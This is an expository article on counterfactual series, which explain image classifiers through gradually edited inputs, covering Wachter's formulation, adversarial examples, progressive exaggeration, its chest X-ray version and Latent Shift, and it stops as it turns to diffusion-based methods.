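# Counterfactual series: mapping a classifier's decision boundary by gradually changing its input

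## Classifiers, decision boundaries and counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual series is a method for explaining the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or loan applications into classes. The series starts with one input, the query, and continues with versions that differ from it a little more at each step, until the classifier puts them in another class. For a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces, the series might run from a closed mouth to a broad grin, with the classifier's score under each picture. A reader can then see where the classification changes and how the face differs from the query at that point. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019) described an early version for image classifiers, which gradually strengthened the visible signs of a class in the query.

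### From an input to a score

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score. A loan application becomes a short list, such as income, age and number of open loans. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 brightness values, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528, because each pixel needs separate values for red, green and blue.

With two classes, a neural network typically computes an unbounded number first, the logit z, and then converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1:

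p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive logits give probabilities close to 1, and large negative ones give probabilities close to 0. "Score" can mean either the logit or the probability. Someone also has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. The usual choice is a probability of 0.5, but a hospital that would rather recall some healthy patients than miss a tumour might choose 0.2. Changing the threshold moves the point where the answer flips but doesn't change the function.

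The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the classifier gives two classes equal probability, so that p = 0.5 and z = 0. Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. With two numbers, the space is a plane and the boundary is a line or curve. With three, the boundary is a surface. With 150,528, it is still a surface with one dimension fewer than the space, but nobody can draw it. If the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the classifier is linear and the boundary is flat. A neural network's boundary can bend and can consist of separate pieces.

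### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations their standard form. They were writing about European data protection law, and wanted an explanation that a rejected applicant could use without learning how the algorithm works. In their example, a lender rejects a person with an annual income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. In general, the explanation lists the actual values of some variables and the values that would have produced a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally, the values change as little as possible.

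To find such a changed input x′ for a query x, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the classifier's score for the changed input, y′ is the score wanted, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises a wrong score and the second a large change. The weight λ goes up until the score comes close enough to the target.

Which change counts as smallest depends on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues compared distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search for an average prediction returned a grade-point average of 8.4, far outside any sensible range, and an exam score of 20.6.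 When they divided each change by the spread of its variable, the same search returned 2.9 and 34.1. As a default, they recommended a weighted Manhattan distance, which adds up the weighted absolute changes and tends to leave most variables unchanged.

### A series in two dimensions

For example, a classifier with two inputs, a and b, might have the logit 2a + b − 4. The query is the point (1, 0). Its logit is 2 − 4 = −2 and its probability is 0.12, so the answer is no.

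The boundary is the line 2a + b = 4. The shortest way to a straight line meets it at a right angle, and here that direction adds two units of a for every unit of b. (The two weights in the logit, 2 and 1, give the direction directly.) Steps of 0.4 in a and 0.2 in b produce this series:

| Point | a | b | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (query) | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.27 |
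| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.88 |

The third point lies exactly on the boundary, so it is the crossing point. Points 4 and 5 are counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the query that the classifier puts in the other class. Although a changes only twice as fast as b, it contributes four times as much to the change in the logit because its weight is also larger. When the logit rises by 1, a contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and b contributes 0.2.

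Each of the four steps covers the same distance, about 0.45, and adds 1 to the logit, but they raise the probability by 0.15, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.15. Further from the boundary, a step from logit 4 to logit 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993, even though the logit responds to the input just as strongly. A flat stretch at the end of a series of probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has stopped responding to whatever is changing.

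Suppose a reader sees only the query and point 5, with their classes. Both numbers went up and the answer changed from no to yes, but the reader can't tell that roughly half of the change would have been enough. A classifier that stayed at 0.12 until a reached 2.5 and then jumped to 0.88 would give the same pair. For a related reason, Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reserves the word counterfactual for the closest input that flips the class. An input further away can also flip the class, but some of the change may be unnecessary. In his example, a loan applicant receives an alternative profile that differs from the closest one only in gender. Gender would look like a cause of the refusal even if it made no difference to the model. The term "counterfactual series" uses the word more loosely, since a series includes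 points well past the boundary. But the series also includes the crossing, so a reader can check which changes had already happened by then.

The intermediate steps are also useful on real images. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) took a handwritten 6 that a small network had classified as a 0 and changed it step by step towards the correct class. The predicted probability of a 6 rose as the stroke at the top left grew longer, which suggests that the network misclassified the original because this stroke was too short.

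The straight route is the shortest only by Euclidean distance. Changing a alone reaches the boundary at (2, 0), after a distance of 1 instead of 0.89. By Manhattan distance, with a and b on the same scale, (2, 0) is closer, with a total change of 1.0 against 1.2 for (1.8, 0.4). Someone who saw only the counterfactual at (2, 0) might wrongly conclude that b plays no part in the decision. Wachter and colleagues explicitly warn that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

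### Why the procedure goes wrong on raw pixels

The toy procedure needs only the direction in which the logit rises fastest. For a neural network, this is the gradient, which the software that trained the network can compute for any input. So it is easy to nudge a photograph's 150,528 numbers along the gradient until the class flips. This usually happens very soon, and the picture looks the same as before. A change that flips the class but is too small or too unnatural for people to see as meaningful is called adversarial.

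*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. If there are n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by ε × m × n. Suppose the toy classifier had 150,528 inputs with weights of average size 0.01, and each input moved by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The logit would rise by about 5.9, which would take a query from −2 to 3.9, and its probability from 0.12 to 0.98, without visibly changing the image.

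Goodfellow and colleagues tried a larger version of this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%. People could still read the digits easily, but they could not recognise any connection between the pattern of the shifts and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Deep networks still had this problem twelve years later. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and sampled images that a standard network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence. Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers, and the sampled images varied in about 3,060 independent directions. Real photographs of a single class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the estimate. To explain the problem, they hypothesize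 that the region the network labels "cat" fills so much of the input space that every picture of a dog lies close to some part of it. Consistent with this, among the 18 networks they tested, those that were harder to fool had class regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust network's class regions still had far more dimensions than real photographs do.

An adversarial change scores very well on Wachter's formula because it reaches the target and hardly moves the input. Wachter and colleagues described adversarial perturbations as "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben makes a good argument against this. If a classifier were never wrong, a 3 would still have a nearest 9, so counterfactuals would exist, but there would be no adversarial examples, because those have to be misclassified. The two concepts therefore differ, even if the same search often finds both.

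A simpler, practical objection to using adversarial changes as explanations is that people cannot interpret a change they cannot see, as Vermeire and Martens (2020) point out in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*. On one of the theories that Freiesleben reviews, adversarial changes exploit patterns that do predict the class but that people do not use. Such a change may well reveal something true about the classifier, but it is useless to someone who wants to know whether the mouth or the hair made the difference. Recent definitions therefore add plausibility as a condition. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, require validity (the class changes), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility (the result looks realistic).

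### Keeping to realistic inputs

Plausibility is hard to achieve because few possible inputs are realistic. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, use a collection of 64 by 64 pixel pictures, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each picture has 4,096 numbers, but once the shape is fixed, four numbers are enough to specify it: size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Together, the heart pictures form a four-dimensional sheet curled up inside a 4,096-dimensional space. Such a sheet, the small part of input space where realistic inputs lie, is called the data manifold. For photographs, nobody knows the manifold's exact shape or dimension, and its existence is a working hypothesis.

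*xGEMs* (2018) illustrates the consequence for counterfactuals with a two-dimensional drawing. The boundary is a straight line, as in the toy example, but the data lie along a parabola. An adversarial search can leave the parabola and end at a point unlike anything in the data. A route along the parabola may be longer, but every point on it is an input that could occur.

One way to keep counterfactuals realistic is to work with pieces of real pictures. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, thought that optimising pixels directly was unlikely to give interpretable results. They took a second picture, which the network already put in the other class, and copied the network's internal features for regions of that picture into the query, one region at a time, until the class changed. In one case the beak was the region that separated a Crested Auklet from a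 Red Faced Cormorant. Vermeire and Martens instead removed segments of the query, and found that without certain segments a "warplane" was classified as a "wing". Both methods produce counterfactuals that people can interpret, but they are less suited to a series because each edit replaces or removes a whole piece, with no intermediate steps.

Gradual change needs a generator, a model that produces realistic inputs from a compact code. The space of these codes is the latent space. Instead of changing pixels, the search changes the code, lets the generator turn it into a picture, and passes that picture to the classifier. According to *LeapFactual* (2025), generative models have become the standard way to avoid adversarial artefacts. A few terms recur in descriptions of them, most of which Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, covers in detail:

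- An encoder is a network that compresses an input into a code.
- An autoencoder is an encoder joined to a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code, and training makes the rebuilt version match the original. (In the variational kind, training also keeps the codes in a smooth cloud, so that a code picked at random usually gives a sensible picture.)
- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.
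- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, which it has learned by predicting the noise in deliberately corrupted pictures.

Oueslati and colleagues write that GANs are often unstable to train and that variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry outputs. They regard diffusion models as the current standard.

Using a generator removes the crudest adversarial changes, but the resulting counterfactuals can still mislead. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's score can also have small local quirks along the data manifold. A search for the nearest image that changes the classification may land on one of these quirks and produce a realistic picture that shows little about how the classifier behaves more generally.

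### One decision and the whole model

A counterfactual, or a series of them, explains one decision, whereas understanding the whole model means knowing how the classifier behaves over all inputs of interest. In the toy example the two happen to coincide. The weights are the same everywhere, so the direction from (1, 0) to the boundary is also the right one from any other query.

This no longer holds if the logit changes slightly, to 2a + b² − 4. The query (1, 0) still has a logit of −2, but the nearest point on the boundary is now (2, 0), so the shortest series changes a and leaves b at zero. That series makes b look irrelevant. Yet at (0, 1.5), where the answer is also no, a small increase in b raises the logit about 1.5 times as much as the same increase in a.

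When Wachter and colleagues allowed race to take only its two recorded values in the law student data, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. The network depended on race, but explanations for white students alone would not have revealed this. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was better than explanations of individual decisions for finding this kind of systematic bias.

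## Training a generator to reach a requested classifier score

A generator can keep counterfactuals realistic, but something still has to steer it across the decision boundary. In *xGEMs*, Shalmali Joshi and colleagues did this with a separate search for each query. They first trained a generator and an encoder on images, without involving the classifier. For a query x, they then computed its code z and adjusted z in small gradient steps to minimise

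L(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y′)

where G(z) is the picture that the generator makes from the code, L measures how much this picture differs from the query, and ℓ measures how far the classifier is from predicting the other class, y′. This is close to Wachter's formula, with the search moved into latent space. The search ends when the label switches, and the picture at the switch is the explanation. Someone could save the pictures along the way and call them a series, but the formula only asks for a class, so nobody chooses which scores those pictures will have.

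*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* replaced the search for each query with a generator trained for one particular classifier. Sumedha Singla and three colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh posted the paper in November 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Once trained, the generator takes a query and a requested change in score and produces the matching picture in a single pass, but each new classifier requires training a new generator.

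### Three requirements and their losses

The method centers on an explainer, a function I(x, δ) that takes a query image x and a desired score shift δ, and returns an image that the classifier f should score at f(x) + δ. If the classifier gives a face a 0.12 probability of smiling, setting δ = 0.6 should return a version of that face with a score of 0.72. Setting δ to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on produces a series of images.

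An adversarial image could also meet this definition. The Pittsburgh team therefore required that the explainer's images look real, that they get the requested score, and that the explainer be able to recover the query. Each requirement has its own loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The classifier stays fixed while three networks train together: an encoder E, a generator G that receives the request along with E's code, and a discriminator D.

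To make the generated images realistic, the team used a conditional GAN, in which the generator and the discriminator both receive a condition c, here the range that the image's classifier score should fall into. The discriminator's loss is max(0, 1 − D(x, c)) for a real image and max(0, 1 + D(x_δ, c)) for a generated one, so it learns to give real images values above 1 and generated images values below −1. The generator's loss is −D(x_δ, c), which falls as the discriminator gives generated images higher values. For real images, c comes from the classifier's score. A face generated for a smile score of 0.9 must therefore look like a photograph and resemble real faces that the classifier scores at about 0.9.

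To make the score agree with the request, the team added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two classes, a requested probability p and an obtained probability q, it is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The loss is zero when the picture's score matches the requested score. If the requested score is 0.9, a picture that scores 0.7 has a loss of 0.12, and one that scores 0.5 has a loss of 0.37.

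Two losses measure recovery. The reconstruction loss is the Manhattan (L1) distance between the pixels of x and I(x, 0), since a shift of zero should return the query. The cycle loss measures whether a shift can be reversed. The changed picture is encoded again and shifted back toward the original score, and the loss is the L1 distance between the result and the query. If the generator had replaced the person's hair or background while adding a smile, it would have trouble restoring them, so the cycle loss discourages changes unrelated to the score, though it can't rule them out.

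The full objective is a weighted sum of these losses. In the main setting, the GAN and KL terms have a weight of 1 and the two recovery terms a weight of 100.

Because of the KL term, training the generator requires the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input. The team called the classifier a black box because they needed neither its weights nor its internal layers, but an online service that returned only a score would not be enough for training. The method also needs a large collection of suitable images, since the discriminator must be trained on real examples across the range of scores.

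### Why the scores go into ordered bins

The team divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gave the generator the number of the bin that contains the requested score, f(x) + δ, instead of the score itself. With ten bins, the face that scored 0.12 starts in bin 2, and a requested score of 0.72 falls in bin 8.

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) built on the same design and kept the bins, because conditional GANs usually handle discrete conditions better than continuous ones. The GAN that the Pittsburgh team adapted also requires discrete conditions, because its discriminator stores one vector for each condition and checks whether an image's features match the vector for that condition.

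In the ordinary version of that GAN, the conditions are unordered categories, such as "dog" and "teapot". Nothing in the design would tell the discriminator that bin 4 lies between bins 3 and 5. The team therefore treated the bins as ordinal, meaning that their order counts. If φ(x) stands for the features that the discriminator computes from an image, the term that checks an image against bin k becomes

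v₁·φ(x) + v₂·φ(x) + … + v₍ₖ₋₁₎·φ(x)

The first vector v corresponds to whether the score lies above bin 1, the second to whether it lies above bin 2, and so on. Bins 7 and 8 share six vectors and differ in one, while bins 2 and 9 differ in seven. Neighbouring bins therefore share most of what the discriminator has learned, which should help the pictures change gradually from one bin to the next.

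### Tests on faces and X-rays

The team tested the explainer on two public image datasets, shrinking every picture to 128 by 128 pixels. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with forty attributes, and the main tests used classifiers for "smiling" and "young". CheXpert has 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,000 patients, and the tests on it used a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart.

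The team plotted the requested scores against the classifier's actual scores. They described the agreement as almost perfect for age and weaker for smiling and cardiomegaly. The actual scores covered the whole range and rose with the requested scores, but the team gave no numerical measure of the error.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues later measured how well requested and obtained scores agreed, when they retrained the method as a baseline for their own. On CelebA, with a smile classifier they had deliberately biased, the correlation was 0.85 and the mean squared error was 0.060. The classifier put 99.2% of the generated pictures on the intended side of the boundary.

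A correlation of 0.85 is weak evidence that a generator can produce whatever score is requested. Suppose that requests are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a generator produces a score of 0 for any request below 0.5 and a score of 1 for any request above it. Its correlation would be 0.87 even though it cannot produce any score in between, and its mean squared error would be 0.083, not very far above the method's 0.060. The method probably did better than this generator, since its error was lower and a second correlation coefficient was 0.91. Still, the square root of 0.060 is about 0.24, so a typical miss was roughly a quarter of the whole range. Getting a picture onto the right side of the boundary is evidently much easier than giving it a particular score.

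The results on synthetic data were mixed. With artificial pictures of skin lesions, the squared error was only 0.03, but the share of pictures on the intended side fell to 81%. With simple coloured shapes, the share was 98% and the squared error was 0.09.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used the coloured shapes to train a classifier that accepted a picture if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so there were two separate ways to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Progressive exaggeration found only one of them. When they modified it to produce two series for each query, both series still made the same change. Different features can produce the same requested score, but the original method returns one answer without showing that there are others.

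For image quality, the Pittsburgh team used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated pictures through a pretrained network and compares the two sets of features. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better.

The team also measured in two ways whether a changed picture still showed the same person. For face verification, they ran the query and the changed picture through a face recognition network and counted a match if the two sets of features were close enough. For latent closeness, they counted how often the changed picture's code was nearer to that of its own query than to that of any changed version of another query.

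| Measure | Method | Smiling | Age | Enlarged heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FID | Progressive exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 | 58.1 |
| FID | xGEM | 106.3 | 117.9 | 326.3 |
| Face verification | Progressive exaggeration | 85.3% | 72.2% | – |
| Face verification | xGEM | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Latent closeness | Progressive exaggeration | 88.0% | 81.6% | 27.9% |
| Latent closeness | xGEM | 88.2% | 89.5% | 2.2% |

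The new method produced much more realistic images than xGEM on all three tasks. Part of this gap surely comes from the choice of generator. For xGEM, the team took a publicly available variational autoencoder designed for 64 by 64 pixel images, enlarged it to 128 by 128 and left the other settings at their defaults. Such autoencoders typically produce blurry images, and these were so blurry that the face recognition network matched none of them. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about whether training an explainer is better than searching for each query.

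xGEM's results also show how little latent closeness means by itself. Its blurred faces did as well as or better than the new method's on this measure and failed face verification completely. The team's explanation is that a variational autoencoder explicitly minimises distance in latent space.

The new method preserved identity better for smiling than for age, presumably because a smile alters only a small part of the face, while ageing alters all of it. X-rays were harder for the explainer, which kept the overall shape and size of the lungs but had trouble with finer details, such as the breast anatomy and the shape of the collarbones. Latent closeness was 27.9% for X-rays, so a reader comparing two X-rays in a series can't assume that every difference between them relates to the heart.

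### What happens when the weights change

The team retrained the age explainer with different loss weights to see what each loss contributes. Each row of the table below changes one weight and leaves the other two at their main settings.

| Setting | FID | Latent closeness | Face verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main setting (GAN 1, KL 1, recovery 100) | 53.4 | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| GAN 0 | 67.2 | 96.1% | 99.8% |
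| GAN 10 | 63.0 | 68.0% | 82.7% |
| GAN 100 | 44.3 | 75.3% | 18.0% |
| KL 0 | 44.9 | 77.2% | 99.4% |
| KL 10 | 62.4 | 71.8% | 96.8% |
| KL 100 | 71.2 | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| Recovery 0 | 72.2 | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| Recovery 1 | 61.6 | 32.2% | 5.5% |
| Recovery 10 | 65.7 | 71.5% | 88.8% |

The recovery losses have the clearest effect. Without them, face verification drops to zero, and latent closeness rises steadily as their weight goes up.

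The other results are harder to interpret. As the GAN weight goes from 0 to 1, 10 and 100, face verification falls from 99.8% to 72.2%, rises to 82.7% and then falls to 18.0%. FID falls, rises and falls again. Face verification also moves up and down as the KL weight changes, with 96.8% at a weight of 10 but 72.2% and 42.2% at the weights on either side. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of variation between training runs. GAN training is often unstable, so some of these reversals may be chance. This makes them poor evidence for fine-tuning the weights. The main setting also isn't the best on every measure.

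The two highest face verification rates, 99.8% and 99.4%, come from explainers trained with one loss removed entirely. An explainer that returned every query unchanged would preserve identity perfectly but explain nothing. Without the KL term, training does less to make the explainer alter the face, so a high identity score and a good FID are easy to get. The comparison therefore also needs to include agreement with the requested score, which the team showed only in a separate plot.

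### A version for chest X-rays

Losing anatomical detail matters more in medicine than in celebrity photographs. If a pacemaker disappears halfway through a series, a radiologist may think the pictures show another patient, or that the pacemaker affected the diagnosis. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the explainer to address this loss of detail. They trained three explainers on 256-by-256-pixel images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, with one each for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid in the lungs).

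In this version, the user requests the final score c directly instead of a shift δ from the current score f(x). Since c = f(x) + δ, only the notation changes, but the request is easier to describe because the user sets c to 0 for a clear negative and 1 for a clear positive.

The more important change is in the recovery loss, which now uses two additional networks. One marks the heart and lungs in the query. The loss then averages the pixel differences within each marked region separately, so that a small region counts as much as a large one. For example, if a region of 2,000 pixels is off by 0.2 per pixel and everything else is perfect, averaging over all 65,536 pixels gives an error of 0.006, which would have little effect on training, while averaging over the region gives 0.2.

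The other network detects foreign objects such as pacemakers and surgical hardware. It finds their locations in the query and computes the probability that an object is at each one. A KL term penalises the generator if these probabilities change in the reconstruction. Both additions apply whether the explainer reconstructs the query directly or from a changed picture.

They helped only partly. Among X-rays with a pacemaker, the detector found the device in 52% of the generated pictures, compared with 40% under the plain L1 loss. For other hardware, the rate rose from 32% to 63%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so these figures are approximate, but many devices clearly still disappeared. To check whether this could distort the explanations for cardiomegaly, Singla and colleagues painted over the pacemaker in 300 X-rays with a positive prediction and ran the classifier again. The score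 changed by 0.03 on average, so a vanishing pacemaker is unlikely to account for much of the score change in those series.

They also repeated the ablation, this time removing one loss at a time. These are the results for cardiomegaly:

| Version | FID, negative group | Decisions flipped | Pacemakers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All losses | 166 | 91% | 52% |
| Without the GAN loss | 200 | 89% | 20% |
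| Without the KL loss | 174 | 43% | 55% |
| Without the recovery loss | 160 | 92% | 19% |

These results are much clearer than those from the face experiments. Without the KL term, the explainer flips fewer than half the decisions, and the rates for the other two conditions are almost the same (43% and 45%). Some decisions still flip, probably because the discriminator continues to associate each bin with real X-rays that the classifier scored in that range. Without the recovery loss, the images look about as realistic as before and flip as many decisions, but the pacemakers mostly disappear. A series can therefore look realistic and get the correct scores but no longer show the same patient.

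With all losses in place, the explainers flipped 91% of decisions for cardiomegaly, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for edema. The query images started with scores below 0.2 or above 0.8, and a flip counted only if the score moved by more than 0.8. xGEM matched the first two figures but reached only 66% for edema, and its images were less realistic for all three conditions. CycleGAN, an image translation method trained without the classifier, made the most realistic images but often failed to flip the decision.

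### Why memory limits the number of bins

More bins would allow finer control over the requested score, but Singla and colleagues chose ten because of how the requested bin enters the generator. Each block of the generator normalises its internal values using statistics from the current batch, the group of images it processes together, and then rescales them according to the bin. Training this efficiently requires a balanced mix of bins in every batch.

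Their batches held 32 images, about three for each of ten bins. With twenty bins, a batch would need about 64 images to keep the same number per bin. Larger images make this harder because fewer fit into a graphics processor's memory at once. A 256 by 256 image has four times as many pixels as the 128 by 128 images of 2019. Singla and colleagues tried several numbers of bins and chose the largest that trained stably and allowed balanced batches to fit into memory. They also drew 2,500 to 3,000 training images for each bin so that no part of the range was short of examples.

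The opposite choice, fewer bins with larger pictures, makes each step cover a wider range of scores, so the pictures change abruptly from one step to the next. A reader sees several features change at once and can't tell which changed first. Singla and colleagues acknowledged that 256 by 256 pixels is still well below the resolution of a standard chest X-ray, and expected processors with more memory to ease the problem.

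### How precise is the dial near 0.5?

With ten bins, requests for scores of 0.51 and 0.59 fall into the same bin, so the generator returns the same picture for both. Because 0.5 is the edge between two bins, no request can specify a picture on the decision boundary. If training requests are spread over a bin, the generator's best compromise is to aim for the middle of that bin. A perfectly trained generator would then step from a score of about 0.45 to about 0.55 and skip the boundary.

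This alone is not a serious loss of precision. Measured in logits, bins of equal probability width are narrowest near 0.5 and get wider toward the ends of the range. The bin from 0.5 to 0.6 covers logits from 0 to 0.41, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 covers 1.39 to 2.20, and the last bin, from 0.9 to 1, covers everything above 2.20.

A bigger problem is that the explainer's images miss the requested bins. If the typical error of 0.24 on CelebA also holds near the boundary, a request for 0.55 could easily return a picture that scores 0.3 or 0.8. The predicted class might then flip at the wrong setting, or flip back and forth as the requested score increases. More bins would help only if the generator also became more accurate.

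The KL loss does little to prevent such errors, because it has no special penalty for landing on the wrong side of the boundary. Returning 0.45 for a request of 0.55 gives the wrong class but a loss of only 0.020, while returning 0.85 for a request of 0.95 gives the right class and a loss of 0.051. For an error of a given size, the loss is smallest around 0.5 if the error is measured in probability, but largest there if it is measured in logits. This is because the same change in probability is a much smaller change in logits near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

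Singla and colleagues tested whether generated pictures reached the requested score more systematically than the 2019 work had. They sorted X-rays into five groups by original score, generated ten pictures for each X-ray, and plotted the average obtained score against the requested score. The two roughly matched, but individual pictures can miss the requested score even when their average matches it. If half the pictures requested at 0.5 scored 0.1 and the other half scored 0.9, their average would be 0.5, although none of them would be near the boundary.

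Anyone with access to the classifier can run a picture through it to check whether the picture reaches the requested score, and the published series print the obtained scores next to the pictures. These scores show which two pictures the decision flips between. But if one picture scores 0.3 and the next 0.8, the explainer has no setting in between, and a reader can't tell which changes between them came before the flip. A search through latent space, as in xGEM, has no bins and can take steps as small as needed. Goldwasser and Hooker returned to this kind of search in 2025, with a framework that can use newer generative models as they appear.

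## Editing a query through a latent space or a diffusion model

A latent search like xGEM's computes a new gradient after every small step. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, made a whole series from a single gradient. They thought GANs were so hard to train that few people would adopt methods based on them. Their method, Latent Shift, needs only a plain autoencoder and an existing classifier. The two are trained separately, and one autoencoder can be used with many classifiers, as long as gradients can be computed through both models.

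### One gradient, many frames

With an encoder E, a decoder D and a classifier score f, the query x has the code z = E(x). For any number λ, Latent Shift computes

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x_λ = D(z_λ)

The fraction is the gradient of the score with respect to the code. A positive λ should raise the score and a negative λ should lower it. At λ = 0, the decoder returns the autoencoder's reconstruction of the query. Cohen and colleagues decoded the code at several values of λ and joined the frames into a looping animation.

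The earlier example with the logit 2a + b − 4 follows the same rule, without an encoder or decoder. Its gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the four points after the query. With images, the shift can only produce changes that the decoder can generate.

The useful range of λ depends heavily on the decoder. It also depends on the query if f is a probability, because the gradient then contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A very confident query therefore needs a λ about 25 times larger to move the code equally far. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues searched for the range separately for each image. They aimed for a score 30% lower at one end and only 5% higher at the other, because diseases were easiest to see when the series removed them, whereas progressive exaggeration had strengthened them. The search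 in their appendix lowers λ by 10 at a time and stops when the score has fallen by 0.5 or starts to rise again, or when λ reaches −1,000.

A 30% fall doesn't always change the classification. An X-ray that starts at 0.95 would end at about 0.65, still well above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the series would contain no counterfactual. To reach one, the user has to keep lowering λ until the score drops below 0.5, which may never happen.

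### What a straight line assumes

Latent Shift computes the gradient only once, so all its codes lie on a straight line. This works well if the direction that changes the score fastest at the query is still a good one further away. With the curved logit 2a + b² − 4, the gradient at (1, 0.5) is (2, 1), so the line changes b half as fast as a. The line meets the boundary near (1.66, 0.83), where the gradient is (2, 1.66). A search that updated its direction would be changing b almost as fast as a by that point, so the straight series makes b look less important than it is.

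The codes on the line also have to decode to realistic pictures. A plain autoencoder learns only from the codes of real pictures, and its training doesn't ensure that codes between or beyond them will decode realistically. Cohen and colleagues took a smooth change in the score along the line as a sign of a good code.

A large latent code produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease. With a smaller code, the heart grew and shrank as a whole, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. The chosen code had 4,608 numbers, about one for every eleven pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray.

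Even a good autoencoder loses something the classifier uses. Encoding and decoding an X-ray lowered the score by 0.12 on average if the patient had the disease, and by 0.04 otherwise. One classifier's average score for pleural effusion in positive cases fell from 0.54 to 0.32 before any shift, so reconstruction alone must have flipped some decisions. A Latent Shift series should therefore show the original picture's score next to the score at λ = 0, so that readers can separate the effect of reconstruction from that of the shift.

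Keeping the autoencoder fixed lets researchers compare different classifiers on the same query. Among classifiers that detect an enlarged heart, Cohen and colleagues found that one responded mostly to one side of the heart and another to both. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) extended this by running other classifiers on the shifted pictures and measuring whether their scores changed together.

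The series can also follow a curved route if the method recomputes the gradient as it goes. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) includes examples made by decoding the latent codes along such a route, from a diseased scan to a normal one, until the classifier reaches a set confidence. This takes more computation than Latent Shift but still gives an ordered series.

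### Getting a gradient from a noisy picture

Diffusion models can edit a query without first compressing it. The edit starts by mixing the query x with random noise ε:

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and the method nudges the picture toward the target class at each one. A penalty for moving away from the query limits other changes. Adding little noise preserves most of the query but makes large edits difficult, while adding more lets the model redraw more of the picture, including parts irrelevant to the decision.

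The nudge comes from the classifier's gradient, but most classifiers were trained only on clean images, so their gradients on a half-noised face provide little useful information. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 dealt with this problem in different ways.

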